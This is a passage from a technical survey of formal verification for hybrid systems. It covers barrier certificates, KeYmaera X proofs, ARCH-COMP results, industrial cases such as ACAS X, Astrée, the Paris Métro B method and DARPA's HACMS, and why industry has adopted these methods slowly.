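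Their paper also contains a theorem with a looser third condition, which requires only that B not increase at points where B is zero. As printed, this condition is too weak. Suppose x increases at the constant rate 1, and let B = x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where its rate of change, 3x², is also zero, so the condition holds. Yet the system moves from x = −1 to x = 1, through the supposed barrier. They imposed a stronger condition in their computations, so the mistake does not affect their examples.

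### Searching with sums of squares

To find a certificate by computer, one fixes the degree of B and leaves its coefficients unknown. The three conditions then require certain polynomials to be nonnegative on certain sets. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard in general, so the usual method looks for polynomials that are sums of squares of other polynomials, a stricter condition that guarantees they are never negative.

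For the spring with friction, the whole proof comes down to three identities that anyone can check by multiplying out:

- −B = (0.25 − x² − y²) + 0.75. The bracket is never negative at a starting state, so B is at most −0.75 there.
- B = 4(x − 2) + (x − 2)² + y² + 3. The first term is never negative at an unsafe state, so B is at least 3 there.
- −dB/dt = 2y², which is a square.

A computer can find such identities by searching for a matrix. Let z be the list of all products of the variables up to degree d. A polynomial of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀQz for some positive semidefinite matrix Q, meaning that Q is symmetric and zᵀQz is never negative, whatever numbers z contains. Finding Q is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve in polynomial time.

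With n variables, Q has C(n + d, d) rows, the number of ways to choose d things from n + d. These are the sizes for a polynomial of degree 4:

| Variables | Rows in the matrix | Coefficients of the polynomial | Unknown entries in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| 10 | 66 | 1,001 | 2,211 |
| 50 | 1,326 | 316,251 | 879,801 |

Prajna and Jadbabaie noted that the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables when the degree is fixed, and they expected their method to scale better than many others. But polynomial growth can still be fast. Thirteen years later, Ahmadi and Majumdar wrote in *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017) that problems of degree 4 or 6 were limited to "a handful or a dozen variables" unless they had special structure, and that 50 variables was far out of reach. They proposed replacing the condition on Q with stricter conditions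 that take less computation to check. This allows larger problems, but the search misses some certificates that the full method would find.

Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei measured this growth in *PRoTECT* (2024) with their own tool, which searches for barrier certificates in this way. The tool took 1.3 seconds on a test problem with four variables, 17 seconds with six and 172 seconds with eight. FOSSIL, a rival tool that trains neural networks as candidate certificates, took 27.5, 11.6 and 21.3 seconds on the same problems.

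### What the search can miss or get wrong

Sum-of-squares programming needs polynomial equations, but a model of a car that turns contains sines and cosines. An engineer can sometimes get round this by adding variables or by enclosing the true equations in polynomial ones. The extra variables make the matrix larger, and the enclosure adds behaviour the real system does not have.

Numerical error is a more serious problem, because it can produce a false proof. Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so the coefficients they return satisfy the conditions only approximately. *Piecewise Robust Barrier Tubes for Nonlinear Hybrid Systems with Uncertainty* (Kong, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019) warns that this sometimes produces a "fake solution", and uses linear programming instead. *Pegasus* (Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues, 2020) shows an example with two variables. The computed region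 looks invariant in a plot of the area around the starting and unsafe states, but a plot of a wider area shows trajectories leaving it.

If the search finds no barrier certificate, the user still doesn't know whether the system is safe. The system may be unsafe, the degree may have been too low, or the right polynomial may be nonnegative but not a sum of squares. Hilbert proved in 1888 that such polynomials exist, and x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is a well-known example.

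Whether the search finds a certificate can even depend on how the user writes the problem down. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) gives an example in which x changes at a rate equal to x, starts at 0 or above, and must not reach −1 or below. The function −x is a valid certificate under a common variant of the third condition, which lets B rise where it is already positive. The search can find this certificate if the user describes the starting states as x ≥ 0, but not if the user describes the same states as x³ ≥ 0.

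Barrier certificates also work for systems with random noise, as Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007) showed in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. In the version that PRoTECT uses, B is never negative, is at most γ at the starting states and is at least λ at the unsafe ones. Its expected value may rise by at most c per step. The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at least 1 − (γ + cT)/λ. With γ = 1, λ = 10 and c = 0.01, this lower bound is 80 per cent for 100 steps and falls to zero by 900. Without noise, Wooding and colleagues can set c to zero and get a guarantee for unlimited time.

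Control engineers use a related idea, the control barrier function, to correct a controller's actions while the system is running.

### Differential dynamic logic

A theorem prover builds a proof from a fixed set of logical rules and checks every step. The best-known prover for hybrid systems is KeYmaera X, which uses differential dynamic logic, developed by André Platzer in the 2000s. Engineers have used KeYmaera X on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

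In this logic a hybrid system is a short program. The program can set a variable, test a condition, choose between alternatives, repeat a block any number of times, or follow a differential equation for any length of time. The formula A → [P] C means that if A is true at the start, C is true after every possible run of the program P.

Suppose a car at position x with speed v must not pass a wall at position m. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses to brake at rate b or accelerate at rate A. The program makes this choice, follows the equations of motion for up to T seconds without letting the car roll backwards, and repeats.

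The loop may repeat any number of times, so a proof cannot go through the repetitions one by one. It uses a loop invariant instead, a statement that is true at the start and that each repetition preserves. A suitable invariant here is v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which means the car could still stop in time if it braked now. This implies that the car has not passed the wall, because v² cannot be negative.

The prover can show that braking preserves the invariant without solving the equations of motion. While the car brakes, v² and 2b(m − x) both change at the rate −2bv, so the inequality between them remains true. This makes it a differential invariant, a property that one can prove by comparing rates of change. The third barrier condition works the same way.

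Accelerating uses up some of the margin. After T seconds at rate A, v² + 2bx has grown by (A + b)(2Tv + AT²), so the controller may accelerate only if

v² + (A + b)(2Tv + AT²) ≤ 2b(m − x).

For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with braking b = 5 metres per second squared, acceleration A = 2 metres per second squared and a decision every T = 0.1 seconds, the wall must be at least 42.8 metres away. The stopping distance alone is 40 metres. The proof holds for all positive values of A, b and T, so an engineer can use the inequality to work out what the controller has to check in any particular car.

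### Real arithmetic and the search for invariants

Once the rules have dealt with the program, only arithmetic remains, such as the claim that if b > 0 and v² ≤ 2b(m − x), then x ≤ m. Algorithms can decide any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. However, the running time of the practical ones can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, as Sogokon and colleagues point out. For example, 2^(2^n) is 65,536 when n is 4 and about 1.8 × 10^19 when n is 6. The car example already has six variables, but its formulas are simple enough not to come near the worst case. Longer formulas with more variables often cannot be decided in practice.

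The undecidability described in the first section also remains, but it now affects only part of the problem. If the equations are polynomial, a computer can always decide whether a proposed invariant made from polynomial inequalities is valid. According to Sogokon and colleagues, generating invariants is in theory the only remaining challenge in proving hybrid systems safe.

In principle, a program could try every polynomial formula in turn, leaving the coefficients unknown and using the arithmetic algorithm to check whether any values work. But each unknown coefficient counts as another variable, and the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so this is practical only for tiny examples. Sogokon and colleagues' program, Pegasus, instead tries faster but incomplete methods, roughly in order of increasing running time. It first looks for quantities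 that stay constant along every trajectory, and it tries barrier certificates late in the sequence.

Each success narrows the region that later methods have to consider. In one example, Pegasus first shows that x₁ stays positive, uses this to show that x₂ stays positive, and then finds a barrier certificate that works inside the remaining quarter of the plane. The final region has sharp corners, so no single polynomial barrier could have produced it. On 150 test problems, combining the methods solved 16 that none of them could solve alone. About two thirds of the problems have only two or three variables, and the largest has 16 variables.

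KeYmaera X treats whatever Pegasus returns as a guess and constructs its own proof, so it would reject the false barrier in the plot described above. Pegasus can safely search with fast, unreliable methods because its mistakes can waste time but cannot make an unsafe system appear safe.

The arithmetic is an exception to this careful checking. KeYmaera X sends it to external programs, Z3 or Wolfram's software, and accepts their answers without checking them. It can check some arithmetic proofs itself, but producing those proofs is too slow to match the best external solvers. Its developers are working on a verified replacement.

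### When a symbolic proof answers the question

The chemical reaction from the previous section shows how much time a symbolic proof can save. Its three concentrations obey these equations:

- dx/dt = −αx + βyz
- dy/dt = αx − βyz − γy²
- dz/dt = γy²

The competition tests three pairs of values for β and γ, and the numerical tools needed between 25 and 6,432 seconds for each pair. KeYmaera X took 0.2 seconds for all three. Adding the equations cancels every term on the right, so x + y + z never changes. The proof has 326 steps, uses no approximation, and holds for unlimited time and for any values of α, β and γ.

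The proof gives exact limits on x + y + z, which meets the benchmark's requirement for tight limits, but it proves nothing else. The numerical tools also calculated limits for each of the three concentrations throughout the 40 seconds. An engineer could use those limits to check whether y ever exceeds some threshold, but would need a new invariant to check this with the prover.

A predator-and-prey model in the same competition shows this limitation more clearly. The two populations follow a closed cycle that cuts through the lower half of a circle and passes very close to its upper edge. Some runs therefore enter the circle once and others twice, and the tools must show that both kinds occur. KeYmaera X proved in 1.7 seconds that the quantity e^(−x−3y)·x·y³ remains constant for any positive starting populations, which fixes the shape of every cycle for all time. It did not prove that both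 kinds of run occur. Geretti and colleagues report that its developers could write part of this question as a purely arithmetic statement, but the arithmetic solvers could not handle it.

This is how the two tools that do not compute flowpipes fared on all seven nonlinear benchmarks in 2026:

| Benchmark | KeYmaera X | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | No result because of a software bug | Cannot express the cosine or the full specification |
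| Chemical reaction | Proved in 0.2 s for any parameters | Cannot express the question, which concerns the width of a computed set |
| Coupled oscillators | Proved for 0.1 of 7 time units, with the coupling fixed | Certificate in 338 s, valid within a numerical tolerance |
| Enzyme activity | Proved for 0.1 of 20 time units | Certificate in 4.4 s, for unlimited time |
| Predator and prey | Proved the conserved quantity but not the crossings | Cannot count crossings |
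| Spacecraft approach | Model written but nothing proved | Cannot handle switching between modes |
| Power grid | Too many variables for the arithmetic solvers | Cannot express the algebraic equations, the jump or the goal |

On the enzyme model, PRoTECT took 4.4 seconds for each of the three starting sets, while some flowpipe tools slowed down sharply as the set grew. PRoTECT's certificates also hold for unlimited time.

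For the coupled oscillators, PRoTECT's developers had to add functions for uncertain parameters and time-dependent certificates before they found a certificate. The solver was numerically unstable, and the conditions hold only to within 10⁻⁷. That would probably convince an engineer, but it is not a proof until somebody checks the certificate exactly.

Many of PRoTECT's other gaps could be closed with more programming. For example, Prajna and Jadbabaie explained in 2004 how to handle switching between modes, and PRoTECT's developers plan to add it. The chemical reaction and the predator-and-prey model are different, because PRoTECT can handle their equations but not the properties to be checked, which are not about whether the system avoids a set of bad states.

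The oscillators and the enzyme model were difficult to verify in KeYmaera X because neither has a convenient conserved quantity. The tool's developers tried a new technique, in which the prover certifies a Taylor model like those the flowpipe tools use. The prover needed 54 million proof steps to cover the first tenth of a time unit for the oscillators, and 23 million for the enzyme model. The developers describe the technique as an early preview that needs to become faster.

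KeYmaera X's developers think people will probably have to write some of the arithmetic proofs for the power grid benchmark by hand. CORA, the only tool that solved it, also relied on its developers' knowledge of power systems.

### How much can a theorem prover do alone?

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for theorem provers, which measures how much help they need. In automatic mode the prover receives only the model and the property. In hints mode it also receives known facts such as loop invariants. In scripted mode a person has written out important parts of the proof. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, give these results for KeYmaera X, with the 2025 figures in brackets:

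| Problems | Automatic | With hints | With scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 small examples of different designs | 50 (50) | 49 (52) | 60 (60) |
| 141 nonlinear continuous systems | 85 (59) | 56 (96) | 101 (107) |
| 8 case studies | 5 (5) | 5 (6) | 8 (8) |

The rise from 59 to 85 in automatic mode is a large improvement for one year on an unchanged set of problems, and it brings that mode fairly close to the 101 that KeYmaera X proved with scripts. The number fell in hints mode because a change to the program's interface removed a fallback. In 2025 the program had switched to full automation whenever the user's hints did not work.

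Some of the remaining problems are also hard for people. HHLPy, a prover that requires users to write the invariants themselves, proved 103 of the same 141 systems. For most of the others, its developers had not found a suitable invariant.

The case studies come closer to engineering practice. Three concern train control, three concern aircraft collision avoidance, and two concern robots that must avoid obstacles. Automatic mode proved five of them in both years, so the improvement on continuous systems made no difference here. With scripts, KeYmaera X proved all eight, in about 9 seconds on average and 31 at most, so checking a finished proof is quick. Writing the script takes skilled labour, and Mitsch and colleagues say that the existing scripts are specialised to single examples.

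There is less evidence about models in the form engineers normally use. Many control engineers draw their designs as block diagrams in Simulink, a commercial modelling program, but the competition includes only five Simulink models. These are a simple cruise control and small teaching examples with at most a couple of modes each. HHLPy proved all five after its developers translated them automatically into the prover's language and added the invariants by hand.

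The same team also verified a larger example from Simulink's documentation, a controller that keeps the water in a tank between two levels. The physics is simple, since the level rises or falls at a constant rate in each mode. But no single invariant covered all the modes, so the team split the system into three cases and wrote invariants for each. HHLPy generated more than 690 statements to prove, and Mitsch and colleagues report that its arithmetic solvers proved them all without further help.

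## Where have these methods been used in industry?

Engineers have used formal proofs on airliners, driverless metros and a military helicopter. Most of those proofs are about the software. Hybrid-system tools produce proofs about how a vehicle moves, and these have mostly stayed in research projects, although one of them led to changes in an aircraft safety system.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

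The US Federal Aviation Administration started ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large passenger aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. It selects this advice using a table of scores, which its designers computed from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. The designers wanted to limit both collisions and needless alarms, so the scores do not always favor the most cautious advice.

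In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues analysed a development version of the table under an FAA contract, working closely with the developers. They wanted to show that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. The table was far too large to verify directly, so they first proved from which positions and speeds each piece of advice is safe. A simpler program then checked the table's advice against that condition at each of its 648,591,384,375 points.

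When the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the lowest path for a pilot who obeys, in the simplest version of the model, is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity until reaching that speed and then hold it. A box around the aircraft, extending 500 feet to each side and 100 feet up and down, moves along this path. If the other aircraft always stays beside or below the box, no near collision can happen. The team proved this in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, using symbols instead of particular speeds and accelerations. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) report in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* that the arithmetic involved 18 variables and that simplifying it took most of the proof effort.

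The model relies on some strong assumptions: neither aircraft turns, the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, and ACAS X has exact data on all positions and speeds. The comparison also leaves out corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is near.

With a three-second delay before the pilot reacts, the 2015 check found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent of the points. At each of these, the table's advice failed the safety condition although other advice would have met it. The other 97.7 per cent were "safe or unresolvable", which includes points where no available advice met the condition, so the figure does not mean that ACAS X was safe 97.7 per cent of the time.

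In one counterexample from the 2016 paper, two aircraft approach head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the other is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500. If both carry on, they pass each other 20 seconds later with 560 feet of vertical separation. But ACAS X tells its pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off immediately at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft climbs only about 68 more feet, and the two pass with about 32 feet between them.

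The developers had already found this behaviour through simulation. However, the 2015 paper reports that its counterexample in a similar case prompted improvements to how ACAS X estimates the time until two aircraft meet.

Many counterexamples were false alarms because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. In the 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues extended their proofs to cover advice that a later instruction can still correct. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. At another 11 to 14 billion points, about 2 per cent of the table, no advice met the condition. The computation took about eight days on a 480-core cluster.

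The researchers describe the comparison as a thorough test, not a verification. ACAS X interpolates between the points of its table, and they had proved nothing about the advice it gives between those points. They also discussed with the developers how to build the proved conditions into ACAS X, for example as a final check that replaces unsafe advice.

### Train control and timed protocols

The European Train Control System permits a train to travel up to a certain point, and the train must be able to stop before it. This resembles the problem of the car and the wall in the previous section. Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, used KeYmaera to prove that trains following the protocol do not collide, even when disturbances affect their motion. They also proved that their limits on the controller's parameters were no stricter than necessary.

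This was an academic study of the protocol, funded by German and US research grants. Later work made the physics more realistic. Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a web page that collects these proofs, lists a 2017 paper on trains with air-pressure brakes and a 2022 paper.

Timed automata, in which the only continuous variables are clocks, found industrial uses earlier. The best-known tool for them is UPPAAL, which researchers in Uppsala and Aalborg released in 1995. Two years later, Havelund, Skou, Larsen and Lund used it on a protocol that the Danish company Bang & Olufsen had built into its audio and video products for over a decade. The protocol was about 2,800 lines of assembly code and had to detect when two devices sent messages at once. It occasionally lost messages, and the company had not found the cause by testing. UPPAAL produced a sequence of events that led to the error. The team then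 corrected the model and proved that the correction worked, and Bang & Olufsen planned to put it into the next version.

In another early project, Lindahl, Pettersson and Yi used UPPAAL to design a prototype gear controller with the Swedish company Mecel. They proved timing requirements, such as a limit on how long a gear change may take. Clocks were enough for both problems because the requirements depended on when events happen, so nobody had to model the engine's detailed dynamics.

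### Cars that check their own plans

A car meets too many different traffic situations for anyone to verify them all in advance. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, therefore proposes verifying each planned manoeuvre while the car is driving, so the computation has to cover only the current situation and the next few seconds.

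Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, computed the areas of road that an automated car and the other road users might occupy. A plan was safe if the car's area never overlapped with another road user's. They demonstrated the method in test drives with a research vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, added a fallback. The car may follow a plan only if it is collision-free and an emergency manoeuvre is available. According to a press release from their university, TUM (*The accident preventers*, 2020), the software looks three to six seconds ahead. To do this quickly, it over-approximates what other road users might do, using simplified models in which they move more freely than they really can.

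The guarantee is only that the car will not cause an accident while others obey the traffic rules. A driver who runs a red light can still hit the car. Pek and colleagues tested the software in simulation, using urban traffic they had recorded in Munich. The simulated car made only safe manoeuvres, even with a planner that ignored all other traffic. BMW helped fund the research, but the work was a study, not a product.

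### Flight-control code

Astrée is a program that analyses other programs without running them. It calculates an over-approximation of the values that each variable can take, much as a reachability tool does for physical states. If any of those values could cause a run-time error, such as a division by zero, it raises an alarm.

Researchers at ENS, a university in Paris, developed the static analyzer Astrée. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, it proved in November 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. ENS then extended Astrée to the A380's software, and Airbus began using it operationally at the end of 2004.

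This proof covered code in a real product, but it showed only that the code was free of run-time errors. Astrée would not have detected a wrong rudder angle if the program had calculated it without causing such an error. The analysis also did not require proving anything about how the aircraft responds to its controls.

Getting such clean results took a lot of specialist work. Souyris and Delmas explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that Airbus needed to reduce the false alarms to zero. They add that this required a tool built for one family of programs, which users could adjust for each program. Airbus engineers had to work closely with the tool's developers.

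Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, reports that in 2002 Airbus also used a tool called Caveat to prove that parts of the A380's code met their detailed requirements, instead of testing those parts individually. The same article says that Lockheed Martin used SPARK, a programming language and toolset designed for proof, on the control software of the C-130J military transport aircraft from 1997, and that BAE Systems later used it to prove critical properties during maintenance.

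Aircraft makers must show regulators that their software meets the DO-178 standard. Its 2011 revision came with a supplement, DO-333, on how formal proofs can count towards certification. Airbus had started using such proofs nine years earlier, though it still needed the regulator to accept its evidence. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that replacing tests with proofs was cost-effective for both Airbus and Dassault. The savings came mainly in maintenance, when engineers had to repeat the same checks after each change.

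Souyris, Wiels and colleagues say in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus had been adding formal techniques to its verification process since 2001. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues later judged the techniques ready for large-scale use.

### Driverless metros

Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains, is the best-known use of the B method. Programmers begin with an abstract specification and add detail in steps, proving each time that the new version still meets the previous one. Once the specification is detailed enough, a tool translates it into ordinary code.

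Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the method, later published figures for Line 14 and for an airport shuttle at Roissy:

| | Paris Métro Line 14 | Roissy airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada code produced | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Statements to prove | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed a person's help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Labour for those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

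The interactive proofs took less than a person-year in each case, which is little for code of this size, but this does not include the time spent writing the specification and the B code. On Line 14, the proofs replaced unit testing, although engineers still tested the whole system.

The B method models software with sets and whole numbers, without differential equations. The proofs show that the code implements its specification, including the rules that keep trains apart. Engineers must establish separately how quickly a train can brake on a wet rail.

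Some of this work has since moved to main-line railways. *Formal Validation and ERTMS Simulation* (2024), a presentation by CLEARSY, the French company that maintains the main B toolset, describes proofs at the level of the whole European train-control system. It also lists a proof of concept with Thales and the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, in which engineers used a formal specification as part of a simulation.

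### A helicopter that resisted hackers

In the 2010s, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS to build vehicle software that attackers could not break into remotely. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is an insiders' account. The attackers, a team of professional security testers, had the full source code but no physical access to the vehicles. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

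At the start, the attackers took control of a commercial quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote most of its software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and proved three things:

- The software has no memory errors of the kind that attackers commonly exploit.
- It discards any message that is malformed or does not come from an authenticated sender.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually reaches the motor controller.

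The attackers spent six weeks on the new version and did not get in.

In the second phase, the team used seL4, a small operating system core that keeps a computer's programs separate from one another. They installed it on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people. The attackers received full control of the section of the computer that ran Linux and a camera application, but they could not reach the flight software. In a flight test of the quadcopter, they destroyed the camera application and the aircraft kept flying normally. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

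Proving seL4 correct took much more work than building it. The system has about 10,000 lines of C and took two person-years to design and write. The proof took another 11 person-years and runs to about 480,000 lines. The team spent nine more person-years on its tools.

These proofs cover how the software handles messages and memory, not the helicopter's aerodynamics. In the third phase, the team added software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area and proved that the software met its specification. Whether the helicopter stays inside also depends on the wind, its engines and its position sensors.

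Even a proof about code can depend on unverified parts. Fisher and colleagues describe a test of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, in which researchers found bugs in its unverified front end and its hardware model. After six years of processor time, they had found no such bugs in the verified part.

DARPA's helicopter was a demonstration vehicle. The programme followed it with studies for military robots, trucks, ships and satellites, and some of these studies included a working prototype. By 2017, companies were also starting to adopt seL4.

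### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Few deployments of hybrid-system proofs from these two years are publicly documented. Companies do not have to publish such work, so there may be more of it. *Formal Verification of Cyberphysical Systems* (Michael, Drusinsky and Wijesekera, 2021) is a roundtable with seven experts. One of them, Sanjit Seshia, said that industry's interest had grown a great deal but had not yet fully led to wider use.

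*Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), an FAA presentation, says that the standard for the airliner version of ACAS X took effect in 2020, but that nobody had applied for certification under it by September 2023. European law had required large aircraft to carry version 7.1 of the older collision avoidance system. FlightGlobal reported that airlines could use ACAS X instead from 10 March 2025. In 2026 the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on both new and existing aircraft.

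Bianco's 2026 opinion article *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* claims that commercial aircraft have used ACAS X "for years". The article does not name any airline or aircraft, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the FAA's 2023 presentation. In any case, regulators did not base their approval of ACAS X on a hybrid-system proof of the whole system, because no such proof existed.

### What the successes have in common

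The projects that produced complete proofs had several advantages. Their designs were small, stable or written with proof in mind, and the property was easy to state. A regulator or customer gave credit for the proof, and the team included specialists. But these are mostly projects that people chose to publish, and unpublished failures may have had the same advantages. Some less successful projects, and one success in a very different setting, help to show which of them matter:

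| Project | Design | Property | Who valued the proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A340 flight control | 132,000 lines from a uniform family of programs | No run-time errors | Airbus and its regulator | Complete proof, in a product |
| Paris Métro Line 14 | Written for proof | Code meets its specification | Metro operator | Complete proof, in a product |
| seL4 in HACMS | 10,000 lines, written for proof | Correct behaviour and separation of programs | DARPA | Complete proof, in flight tests |
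| Large concurrent Airbus program | 1.6 million lines | No run-time errors | Airbus and its regulator | Many alarms after four years |
| ACAS X | Large table, not designed for proof | No near collision | FAA | Design flaws found, no complete proof |
| Facebook's mobile apps | Millions of lines, constantly changing | No null-pointer errors or resource leaks | Facebook itself | In daily use |

The concurrent Airbus program is a useful comparison with the A340's because the company and the property were the same. *INS*, a page from the French research funding agency ANR, describes AstréeA, a version of Astrée for software that runs several tasks at once. After four years, AstréeA could analyse the whole program but still raised many alarms. The program was 12 times as large as the A340's, but concurrency also makes analysis harder, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from size alone.

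ACAS X had a clear property to verify, expert researchers and a regulator that paid for the work, but these were not enough for a complete proof of a design that engineers had optimised for other purposes. The project was still useful because its counterexamples gave the developers new test cases.

Facebook uses formal methods to check its apps, although no regulator required it to and its programmers change the apps thousands of times a day. Its tool, Infer, checks each change in under ten minutes, and programmers must deal with any problems it reports before they can add the change. Amazon also checks the designs of its cloud services without a regulator requiring it. *Formal Methods* (Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, 2020) attributes Facebook's effort to the huge cost of failures and Amazon's to promises in its contracts.

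Companies can therefore use formal verification without a regulator or a frozen design. A company may have its own financial reasons to verify software, and it can keep up with constant changes if the tool is fast and the property is modest. However, neither example requires a model of a physical machine. Infer can work directly from the code, whereas a proof about an aircraft's motion also needs equations for the aircraft, the pilot and the surrounding traffic.

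The need for specialists is harder to dismiss. Huisman and colleagues say that many industrial successes each depended on one academic who pushed for the project, built a relationship with the company and adapted the tools to its software.

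## Why did companies not adopt them more widely?

Engineers who tried formal verification in industry say slow computation was only part of the problem. They spent much of their effort producing a model that a tool could read and a requirement that it could check. They then had to persuade companies that already paid for testing to pay for proofs too.

Scania, a Swedish maker of trucks and buses, ran six case studies of formal verification over eight years. In *Formal Verification in Automotive Industry*, Nyberg, Gurov and colleagues report some successes but say they "failed to introduce formal techniques on a larger scale". Master's students did much of the work in projects lasting several months, so the studies mostly show what a modest investment can achieve.

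Rockwell Collins, an American avionics company, got further in twenty years of trials. Miller reports in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that by the end of one project, the developers of a cockpit display system were checking their own design with a model checker after every change. Both companies worked mainly on software rather than on how vehicles move, and hybrid systems present the same difficulties as well as some extra ones.

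### Models that the tools cannot read

Most hybrid-system tools expect a hybrid automaton or a set of equations, but car makers usually have Simulink diagrams of the controller and the plant (the machine it controls).

Fehnker and Krogh (2004), in *Hybrid system verification is not a sinecure*, used an electronic throttle controller to illustrate that verifying a hybrid design is not automatic, even though model checking is. Someone has to make a series of choices to turn an informal description into a formal model and requirement. In *Testing the Electronic Throttle Control*, another team took a Simulink model from a group at Berkeley and rewrote it in CHARON, a hybrid-systems language, before generating tests from it.

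In *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems*, Jin, Deshmukh and other engineers in Toyota's powertrain group explain that such models are hard to translate because they contain lookup tables, varying delays, highly nonlinear equations and a great deal of switching. Some components are black boxes whose equations nobody outside the supplier knows.

A lookup table is a grid of values, such as the air flow at each of 20 throttle angles and 20 engine speeds. The model interpolates between the grid points, using a different formula in each of the table's 361 cells, so an exact hybrid automaton could need 361 modes. Two such tables with different inputs could need 130,321 modes.

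Delays cause a different problem. Exhaust gas takes time to reach the sensor that measures it, so the sensor's next readings depend on all the gas already in the pipe. A hybrid automaton must use a finite list of variables, and no finite list can describe that gas exactly.

Researchers can sometimes simplify these features away. *PWA Approximations for a Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark* replaces the engine's lookup tables with polynomials and obtains a plant model with two continuous variables, the intake pressure and the measured air-fuel ratio. But Jin and colleagues consider it "nearly impossible" to simplify a complex industrial system in a way that is both accurate and sound.

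Simulink also lacks a complete published mathematical definition of what its diagrams mean, so two reasonable translations of the same diagram may behave differently. Miller thinks this matters less than it seems, because any language that can run simulations and generate code probably has a consistent meaning, even if nobody has written it down, and a translator can capture that meaning for the parts of the language engineers use.

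Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built such a translator and used it on the cockpit display system, which had 16,117 basic Simulink blocks in five separately analysed components. The team checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. When Lockheed Martin's engineers supplied models of an unmanned aircraft, the team had to extend the translator to handle features that the display system had not used. The extension was ordinary programming work, and it succeeded. But both sets of models contained only yes-or-no values and short lists of options, with no differential equations.

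Scania's engineers faced the same choice between convenience and power when they tried two tools on a truck's fuel gauge. Simulink Design Verifier, which is built into Simulink, was easy to learn because they could write requirements as familiar blocks. But it took up to 238 seconds to check a single requirement, which worried Nyberg and colleagues because the system was so simple. UPPAAL was much faster, but the engineers first had to remodel the gauge by hand as timed automata and convert its fractions to whole numbers. They ran out of time before checking all seven requirements.

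### Requirements that nobody can check

According to Jin and colleagues, Toyota's requirements were often carefully written documents in plain language, or broad aims such as reducing exhaust emissions. Often no record linked such an aim to a numerical target for a particular component.

Requirements can also be ambiguous, contradict one another, or be too numerous to manage, according to *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2016).

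Two efforts to verify Scania's steering software left out many of its requirements. One module had 27 requirements, but only 14 of them specified outputs in terms of inputs and concerned that module alone. The team proved ten of these, ran out of time for the other four, and found a possible contradiction between two requirements. A later study of the steering system began with 32 requirements. The team could not express 11 of them in its tool's logic, because some described no relation between inputs and outputs and others referred to a particular test rig. The other 21 needed extensive rewriting.

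Another Scania module, which calculated torque losses, had a flow chart as its specification. The team never managed to prove the property it wanted, partly because the description was too vague.

When a requirement was unclear, the Scania engineers looked at the code to work out what it meant. Nyberg and colleagues recognised the danger that if the code is wrong and the formal requirement comes from the code, the proof will succeed anyway. The verification may therefore have checked the software only against its own behaviour, rather than against what anyone intended.

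Formal requirements can also contain mistakes. In the roundtable by Michael and colleagues, Knut Åkesson, a professor of automation, said that when a tool reports a violation, the fault is often in the formal requirement rather than the design.

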